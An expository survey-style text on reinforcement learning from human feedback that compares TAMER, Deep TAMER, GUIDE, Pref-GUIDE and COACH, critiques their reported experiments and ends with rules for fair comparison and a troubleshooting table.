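The simulated trainer ignores walls when it measures the agent's distance to the goal, which puts Deep TAMER at a disadvantage. If the agent has to move away from the goal to get around a wall, the simulated trainer punishes that step, whereas a person would probably praise it. Deep TAMER relies on the trainer's feedback to account for where an action leads, but DQN-TAMER can learn the detour from environment reward.

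The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the improvement over the baselines as slight. It also questions whether feedback based on this distance represents human feedback, since people tend to praise more than they punish and change their feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

Arakawa and colleagues did involve a person in a demonstration with a small robot car in a physical maze. A camera recorded the trainer's face, and a network counted a happy expression as +1 and expressions such as anger or sadness as −1. The network got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the car still learned the maze. If such errors are random, a true rating of +1 becomes an average of

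0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−1) = 0.7

and a true rating of −1 becomes −0.7. The errors shrink the difference between good and bad actions without reversing it, although the agent needs more feedback to detect it. Errors that happen mostly in certain situations would be more harmful.

### Continuous ratings in GUIDE

Six years later, *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) ran a much larger test, with 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks. Trainers gave a rating at every step by where they held the mouse over a window, instead of pressing keys. This allows finer distinctions than two keys and avoids having to interpret silence. However, if a trainer looks away without moving the mouse, the program will keep receiving her last rating.

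The agents learned three tasks from images. In a modified version of Bowling, the agent chooses three numbers before each throw: the starting position, the point at which to steer and the direction. In Find Treasure, it explores a maze that it can only partly see. In Hide-and-Seek, it has to catch another agent in a maze. People gave feedback for 10 minutes, and then a model of their ratings provided it for another 10.

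GUIDE adds the trainer's rating to the environment reward and maximizes return with DDPG, an actor-critic reinforcement learner. Zhang and colleagues compared it with DDPG alone and with their own continuous version of Deep TAMER, which uses an actor and a critic. The two methods that learn from people differ in several respects:

| | GUIDE | Continuous Deep TAMER |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A rating at every step | Separate positive or negative signals |
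| Timing | Constant delay of 2 s in Bowling and 1 s in the mazes | Uniform window of 0.2–4 s in Bowling and 0.2–1 s in the mazes |
| Environment reward | Added to the rating | Not used |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0 |

In Bowling, all the methods performed about equally well, though GUIDE did slightly better than DDPG. The differences were large in the mazes, where GUIDE's success rate, averaged over all 50 trainers, was up to 40 percentage points higher than continuous Deep TAMER's. Zhang and colleagues also report a success rate up to 30 percent higher than DDPG's and 50 percent higher than continuous Deep TAMER's. If the 30 and 50 percent figures refer to the same task and moment, continuous Deep TAMER did worse than DDPG, which received no human feedback.

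These results are the best evidence that a myopic agent trained only on human feedback struggles in image-based navigation, but they don't show why. The mazes gave 10 points for reaching the target and took away 1 for each step, and Deep TAMER did not use these rewards. GUIDE's advantage could come from this extra information, from looking ahead, from finer ratings or from better timing. Zhang and colleagues did not test GUIDE without environment reward, or Deep TAMER with continuous ratings.

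GUIDE looks far ahead with a reward that includes human praise, so one might expect it to circle in front of the goal. The environment reward makes this unattractive in the mazes. If ratings run from −1 to 1 and the program adds them without rescaling, the highest possible reward for a step that doesn't reach the target is

1 − 1 = 0

No loop can then have a positive total reward, however generous the trainer is. A designer who uses GUIDE with a smaller step penalty, or none, would lose this protection. In the Bowling version, every episode has exactly ten throws, so the agent can't postpone the end.

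Zhang and colleagues also gave the trainers six short tests of skills such as reaction time and mental rotation. The 15 people with the highest scores trained better agents, and the association across all trainers was significant (p = 0.001). The printed correlation coefficient, 7.522, must be a mistake, because a correlation can't be greater than 1. The association suggests that results from a handful of selected trainers may not apply to other people, though it doesn't establish that these skills caused the better training.

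### Turning ratings into preferences

GUIDE's model of the trainer has the same weakness as Deep TAMER's replay buffer. It treats ratings from the first and tenth minutes as equally good evidence. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reused the feedback from the 50 GUIDE trainers and tried to remove the effect of the trainers' changing standards. They trained no new agents with live feedback, and their method applies after the trainer has left.

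They first looked for nearly identical behaviour that the same person had rated at different times. For each task, they picked eight short clips from one trainer's session and, for each clip, found the most similar one at least 100 steps away. The ratings often differed greatly, though the inconsistency was less obvious in Bowling than in the mazes. This is close to the comparison needed to test whether trainers raise their standards, but Ji and Chen don't show that later ratings were consistently lower. Fatigue, inattention or a difference in the situation that the images don't show could also explain the mismatch.

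Pref-GUIDE therefore compares ratings only with others given at about the same time. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover about five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. In each pair, the behaviour with the higher rating counts as preferred, unless the ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, which counts as a tie.

Suppose a trainer rates behaviours A and B as 0.6 and 0.2 early in training, and 0.1 and −0.3 later. She prefers A both times, but her early rating of B is higher than her late rating of A. A regression fitted only to those two ratings would rank B first, while comparing only ratings given within five seconds of each other would always rank A first.

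The reward model then learns to predict these preferences. It gives each behaviour a score r and calculates the probability that the trainer prefers A to B as

P = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both leaves this probability unchanged. In an episodic task, however, adding a constant to the scores can change whether reaching the goal is worthwhile for an agent that looks ahead. A designer therefore has to set the level of the scores separately, for example by subtracting their average.

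This constant does not affect a myopic agent, but these pairs cause it another problem. The agent must choose the best action in a given state, whereas two moments in a five-second window usually show different states. A trainer may rate the second moment higher only because the agent is closer to the treasure by then.

With the 15 trainers who had the highest test scores, the preference model outperformed GUIDE on all three tasks. With all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure, because each model relied on one person's feedback and some people gave poor feedback. Ji and Chen then had all 50 models vote on each pair and trained a new model on the resulting labels, which ranged from near 0.5 for an even split to near 0 or 1 for a clear majority. This version performed best with both groups. In the two mazes, it also beat an expert-designed reward function.

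The voting version uses up to 500 minutes of feedback, 50 times as much as a single trainer provided for GUIDE. Ji and Chen partly controlled for this by training one model on all the trainers' pooled data, which did not beat voting in either maze. Voting makes sense when all the trainers want the same thing, such as finding a treasure, but it is less suitable for an agent that should follow one person's preferences, because the majority would outvote her.

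### Deep TAMER as a baseline

Deep TAMER has become a standard example of learning from human feedback alone, but researchers don't always compare new methods with it. Ji and Chen compared Pref-GUIDE with GUIDE, ordinary DDPG and DDPG with expert-designed rewards, but not with Deep TAMER. It would have been a useful comparison in Bowling, where continuous Deep TAMER had done about as well as GUIDE.

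*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes both TAMER and Deep TAMER as "reward replacement", because the agent maximizes predicted human reward instead of a task reward. It puts COACH, which uses feedback to adjust the policy directly, in a separate class. COACH treats feedback as a judgement of how an action compares with the agent's current behaviour, so praise can fade as the agent improves without implying that the action has become worse.

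Other recent work keeps human ratings but changes how the reward model learns from them. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares its method, R4, with an earlier rating-based method on three simulated control tasks. With a fixed set of ratings, R4's reward models led to faster learning or higher final returns on all three (p < 0.03). A reinforcement learner maximized the learned reward, so these results are weak evidence of how well R4 would work with a myopic agent.

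Anyone who uses Deep TAMER as a baseline should check which version they are running. The documentation for CREW, the platform that supplies the continuous version, says the original relies on DQN, which is misleading. Warnell and colleagues borrowed the layout of DQN's outputs and adapted its replay buffer, but their labels come entirely from the trainer and include no estimate of future reward. A program that trained Ĥ with DQN's usual update would implement a different method.

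A fair comparison also has to give both methods the same information. GUIDE would run without environment reward and with several values of γ, and continuous Deep TAMER would receive the same ratings with the same constant delay. If Deep TAMER still did much worse in the mazes, its short-sightedness would be the likely cause. If the gap closed, the environment reward or the better ratings would explain most of GUIDE's advantage.

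## Checking whether the training worked

A TAMER agent can always take the action with the highest predicted human reward and still do the task badly. The trainer's own reward function, H, exists only in her judgement, and Knox and Stone call measuring an agent directly against it "impractical to impossible", so a designer has to measure something else.

The model's accuracy on held-out signals is easy to calculate, but a more accurate model can lead the agent to choose a worse action. Suppose a trainer would give 1.0 to the best action and 0.9 to the next best. A model that predicts 0.9 for the best action and 1.0 for the next best is off by only 0.1 on each, yet the agent takes the worse action. A model that predicts 0.3 and 0.1 is off by 0.7 and 0.8, but the agent takes the best action.

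The total human reward collected during training is also an unreliable measure of whether the training worked. It is higher when the trainer is generous and lower when a satisfied trainer stops giving feedback. In the tests with stored Mountain Car models, agents with a high γ collected more predicted human reward than myopic ones but never reached the hilltop.

### Scoring with a reward the agent never sees

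Knox and Stone scored agents by the hidden environment reward. In Mountain Car, this reward is −1 per time step, so an episode of 150 steps scores −150. The score also allows a comparison with reinforcement learners, which do learn from this reward.

This score measures the trainer and the agent together. If it is low, the trainer may have misunderstood the task, or the agent may have learned badly from good feedback. A simulated trainer can help separate these causes, because the designer writes its rating function and can check whether the agent ranks actions in the same order. But a simulated trainer gives only the kinds of feedback the designer thought of.

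An environment reward is less useful when the trainer's aim is personal. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, recommend TAMER for adapting a robot's behaviour to one person's wishes. They planned to let conference visitors teach a simulated robot either to follow or to avoid them. A score for staying close would rate every robot successfully taught to avoid its trainer as a failure.

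In such a task the trainer has to set the standard, but her impression at the end of a session is weak evidence that the training worked. She has mostly seen the situations she taught, and she may be ready to stop. Before training, a designer can ask her to write down the correct action in, say, 40 situations, including some she is unlikely to see during training. After training, someone else can put the agent in each situation and count how often its action matches hers. If her wishes change during training, she can revise the list before she sees the results.

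### Tetris: fast learning, low final scores

This table compares the average over nine trainers' third runs with results that Knox and Stone took from earlier papers:

| Learner | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at its peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| RRL-KBR, a reinforcement learner | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
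| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| CE+RL, a search over weights | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER's early advantage is large. Knox and Stone's Sarsa(λ) agent reached only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. The closest competitor was a version of RRL-KBR that cleared about 42 lines in its third game. Its developers rejected it because by the fifth game it had lost what it had learned, and it eventually played worse than a random player. The table omits this version and lists 5 lines for RRL-KBR, which makes the early gap look wider than it was.

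The policy iteration row in Knox and Stone's table is also doubtful. They write that this method starts from hand-coded weights that already clear about 30 lines per game, which doesn't fit a score of about 0 at game 3. They also say it reaches several thousand lines after about 50 games, while the table gives 1,500.

None of this affects the comparison of final performance, in which the genetic algorithm's peak is almost 9,000 times as high as TAMER's. Knox and Stone accept that well-tuned autonomous learners do better in the end and claim only that TAMER reaches a good policy sooner.

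With nine trainers, one lucky game can change the average a great deal. The best game by any agent cleared 809 lines and was that agent's ninth. It added about 90 lines to the game 9 average, which is more than the whole average at game 3, so Knox and Stone did not treat the higher score in game 9 as an improvement. A median, or a plot with one point for each trainer, would have made this clear without a footnote.

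The three games also don't include the trainers' practice. Knox and Stone told trainers from outside computer science to expect about 10 minutes of practice, followed by about 15 minutes of the real experiment.

### Mountain Car: a closer contest

The Mountain Car results combine the second and third agents from each of 19 trainers, with 20 episodes per agent. Knox and Stone compared these agents with two Sarsa(λ) agents that used the same kind of linear model and features. They had tuned one Sarsa(λ) agent for the highest total reward over 3 episodes and the other for the highest total over 20.

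On average, the TAMER agents did better than the 3-episode Sarsa agent throughout. They beat the 20-episode agent for the first five episodes, and then the two performed about equally well. Because of this early lead, the TAMER agents earned more total reward over the whole run than either Sarsa agent. This matters when every slow attempt has consequences, as it would for a physical vehicle.

Agents taught by the best five trainers consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while those taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than the 20-episode agent. But Knox and Stone picked these groups by their results over all three runs, including the two used in the comparison. Sorting trainers this way produces a gap even when they are equally skilled. If their scores differed only by chance and followed a normal distribution, the top five of 19 would average about 2.4 standard deviations higher than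 the bottom five. Ranking the trainers on their practice run and comparing them on the later two would show how much of the gap comes from skill.

The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better. This shows that a trainer can succeed without that background, but four people are too few to show that it makes no difference.

The learning curves understate the effort both methods require. TAMER's curves omit the practice run. The Sarsa curves omit the tuning, in which Knox and Stone changed one setting at a time, kept the best value and repeated this at least 50 times. Tuning this way on a real car would take far more than 20 episodes. Sarsa needs no trainer, though, while a TAMER trainer whose episodes average 150 steps spends about 7.5 minutes watching each run and over 22 minutes on all three.

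### Five behaviours on a physical robot

Knox and colleagues had no environment reward for scoring the robot Nexi. Knox, the only trainer, used a movable object to teach it to:

- go to the object and stop in front of it;
- keep a conversational distance from it, about two feet;
- look away from it;
- turn from side to side unless the object was close in front, like a child who wants a toy back;
- move as if the object were a magnet repelling its back.

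He eventually succeeded with all five. The total time includes periods when he had switched learning off:

| Behaviour | Total minutes | Minutes of active training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Go to the object | 38.5 | 27.3 |
| Keep a conversational distance | 11.4 | 9.5 |
| Look away from the object | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Turn from side to side ("toy tantrum") | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Move as if repelled ("magnetic control") | 16.4 | 7.3 |

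These times cover only the successful sessions. Knox and colleagues published videos of some failed sessions but did not report how many sessions failed. Nearly all the failures came from a mismatch between what the robot was doing and what the trainer thought it was doing.

The most common mismatch occurred when the object moved out of range of the room's cameras, which tracked its position, and the robot kept using the last position it had received. Knox then praised and punished Nexi based on the object's actual position, which differed from the one in the robot's data. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object. Nexi also took a moment to start moving after it chose a new action, so the researchers made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, long enough for the trainer to see and judge it.

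After they added the alarm, Knox taught the last four behaviours in consecutive sessions. Training times were also shorter, but the alarm may not be the reason. Knox had also gained half a day of experience and switched to a training strategy that seemed to work better, and "go to the object" may have been harder to teach.

The study shows that the same algorithm can learn quite different behaviours on a real robot. It is weaker evidence that people could customize a robot at home, because the only trainer had helped to invent the method and also judged whether he had succeeded. The researchers published maps of the predicted reward for each action at each position of the object. A designer can use such a map to look for positions where the robot would choose the wrong action before testing them on the physical robot.

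### The objection from COACH

TAMER's labels will contradict each other if the trainer's rating of an action also depends on how well the agent has been behaving. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test whether trainers rate actions this way.

Each person taught a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the last of three episodes it always took an acceptable detour, but in the first two it had crossed the forbidden squares, taken the same detour or taken the best route. People rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. These are their ratings of the first step of the last episode:

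| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---:|---:|
| Worse than the detour | 9.8 | 24 |
| The same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Better than the detour | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers who had just seen bad behaviour praised the same step that others punished. The first group differed significantly from both of the others (p < 0.01). This is better evidence for Knox and Stone's conjecture about rising standards than a decline in feedback, which boredom could also explain. But the comparison is between different people, so it doesn't show that an individual trainer's standards change.

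MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage of an action under the agent's current policy π:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Both values are calculated as if the agent follows π afterwards. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 if the agent nearly always takes the worst action, and about −1 once it nearly always takes the best. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers deliberately judge an action against the animal's current behaviour in this way.

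The dog experiment fits this proposal only in part. An action that the agent always takes has an advantage of 0, so people who saw the same detour three times should have given neutral ratings, but they gave clearly negative ones (p < 0.01). They seem to have judged the detour partly against the best route, as TAMER assumes, and partly against the dog's past behaviour.

### How COACH learns, and how TAMER compared

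MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for feedback of this kind. It has no model of human reward. It stores a policy that gives each action a probability, and after feedback f it changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ by

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Moving θ in the direction of the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes the action more likely. Any praise, however weak, therefore makes the action more likely, and any punishment makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) stops actions from gaining an advantage merely because the agent takes them more often.

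One of the researchers used COACH and TAMER to teach five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. COACH learned each behaviour in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones, such as following a ball, but tended to forget earlier lessons. It failed to learn to travel back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, or to approach the cylinder after the trainer had led it there with the ball.

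The second failure follows from the set-up. The trainer gave a single +4 for the whole approach. COACH applied this reward to past actions with a weight that takes almost four minutes to fall by half. TAMER credited only actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the reward, so it could not have credited the earlier part of the approach. A trainer who knew this would have praised each step along the way.

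The forgetting is more troubling because it can happen during ordinary use. MacGlashan and colleagues taught the robot to stay still near the ball with many quick presses, which added up to a large reward. They then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they praised it once for this, it moved forward.

This happens because weak praise can be lower than the prediction. Suppose the model predicts 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward, and each signal closes 40% of the gap between prediction and rating. A single +1 changes the prediction for staying to

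4 + 0.4 × (1 − 4) = 2.8

which is below 3. The trainer praised the right action and the agent abandoned it.

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the methods on a grid with simulated feedback, running each combination 99 times. TAMER did slightly better than COACH when the feedback marked correct actions. When the feedback was the advantage under the agent's current policy, TAMER did very badly at first. Its median result approached COACH's after about 10 episodes, but 29% of its runs had not improved after 100 episodes.

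That 29% may not apply to TAMER as Knox and Stone designed it. As printed in the paper, the simplified agent's update is α × f, which does not subtract the current prediction. An agent with this update adds up all past feedback, so after ten ratings of +1 it needs ten of −1 to get back to 0. Under TAMER's usual update, the effect of old praise can fade much sooner. The simplified agent also chose its action at random on a fifth of its steps. Since the printed update is less adaptable, the test probably underestimates how well TAMER handles changing feedback.

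### What a TAMER designer can reply

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, tested TAMER on a 10 × 10 grid with three kinds of simulated feedback. It did well when the feedback was 1 for a correct action and 0 for any other. It did badly when the feedback was the task's own one-step reward, as expected of an agent that doesn't look ahead. It also had difficulty with advantage feedback, although the results are averages of only 10 runs.

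Shah and colleagues nevertheless outline a defence. A TAMER agent keeps updating its model, so it can follow feedback that changes. If it keeps up, choosing the action with the highest predicted reward should work, because the action with the highest advantage is the right one to take. They call this action optimal, which is slightly too strong because it is only the best single change to the current policy. The agent may have to repeat the process several times before its behaviour is optimal.

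The harder condition to meet is keeping the agent's predictions current as its policy changes. A policy change can alter the advantage of every action in a state, but the agent gets new feedback only on the action it takes, so its predictions for the other actions become out of date. For example, if the agent has just moved from the worst of three actions to the middle one, pure advantage feedback falls to 0, so the agent makes no update and never tries the best action.

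The dog experiment suggests that people are more helpful than this. They punished the dog when it kept taking the detour, and punishment makes a greedy TAMER agent try something else. The experiment doesn't show whether such punishment is enough in a task with many states.

A designer can also reduce the damage from weak praise by limiting how much repeated presses add up, which keeps early predictions from rising far above later ratings. The designer could also skip the update when the trainer praises an action but the prediction is higher than her rating. Praise could then never lower a prediction, but an overrated action would stay overrated until she punished it. These studies did not test either change against COACH.

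### Rules for a fair comparison

Many of the problems above come from leaving something out of the count. A developer who compares TAMER with another method should follow these rules:

1. **Count practice.** Report how long each trainer practised, and show the practice runs alongside the measured ones.
2. **Count preparation.** Include the data and time spent on tuning, hand-coded starting weights and pre-training, such as Deep TAMER's encoder.
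3. **Count human time as well as agent steps.** Include instructions, pauses and checks. "Magnetic control" took Nexi 7.3 minutes of active training, but the session took more than twice as long.
4. **Report every trainer and every session.** State how many sessions failed and why. Ji and Chen's basic preference model, for example, beat GUIDE on every task only when they left out the trainers with lower test scores.
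5. **Treat the trainer as the unit of analysis.** Testing nine agents for 100 games each gives a precise score for those nine agents, but it is still a sample of nine trainers.
6. **Let people teach each method in a way that suits it.** Use trainers who did not develop either method, and assign them to the methods at random. Feedback recorded with one agent may be wrong for another that behaves differently.
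7. **Run the published algorithm.** Check that the update subtracts the prediction, that γ is 0, and that silence has the intended effect.

### Diagnosing a poor result

Before changing the algorithm, a designer should compare the agent's data with what the trainer sees, since a mismatch between them caused most of Nexi's failed sessions. The designer should then switch learning off and test a saved copy of the agent, as Knox and colleagues did in their 2012 study. If the agent behaves well with learning off and badly with it on, the new feedback is causing the problem. If it behaves badly in both cases, the problem is already in the model or the action selector.

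| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stalls or circles near the goal | γ is above 0, or the model predicts nearly the same reward for several actions | Freeze the model and set γ to 0. If the agent still stalls, print its predictions for every action at that point | Keep γ at 0. If the predictions are too close, give clearer feedback there or add features that separate the actions |
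| It keeps repeating an action the trainer once praised | Lock-in, with alternatives it has never tried | Look for untried actions with predictions still at 0, then punish the repeated action several times | Punish mediocre actions sooner. Add exploration if the trainer doesn't know a better action |
| It unlearns something it did well | Praise below the prediction, updates during silence, or overlapping features | Log each prediction before and after every update, and look for praise that lowers it | Limit the size of early rewards, skip updates during silence or separate the features |
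| Feedback changes the wrong action | A wrong delay distribution or late time stamps | Script a mistake at a known time and check which steps receive credit | Time-stamp each signal and refit the distribution to measured delays |
| It does well with only one trainer | That trainer's practice, strategy or knowledge of the algorithm | Give new trainers fresh agents and the same written instructions | Teach the successful strategy, allow more practice or change the display |

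A robot that stands still in front of its goal may be avoiding the end of the task, repeating an action the trainer once praised (lock-in), or acting on the old position of an object that has moved. At γ = 0, its predictions for each action help identify the cause. Nearly equal values point to weak feedback or features, while one high value among zeros for untried actions points to lock-in. If the predictions are correct for the object position stored in the robot's data, the designer should check the sensors.
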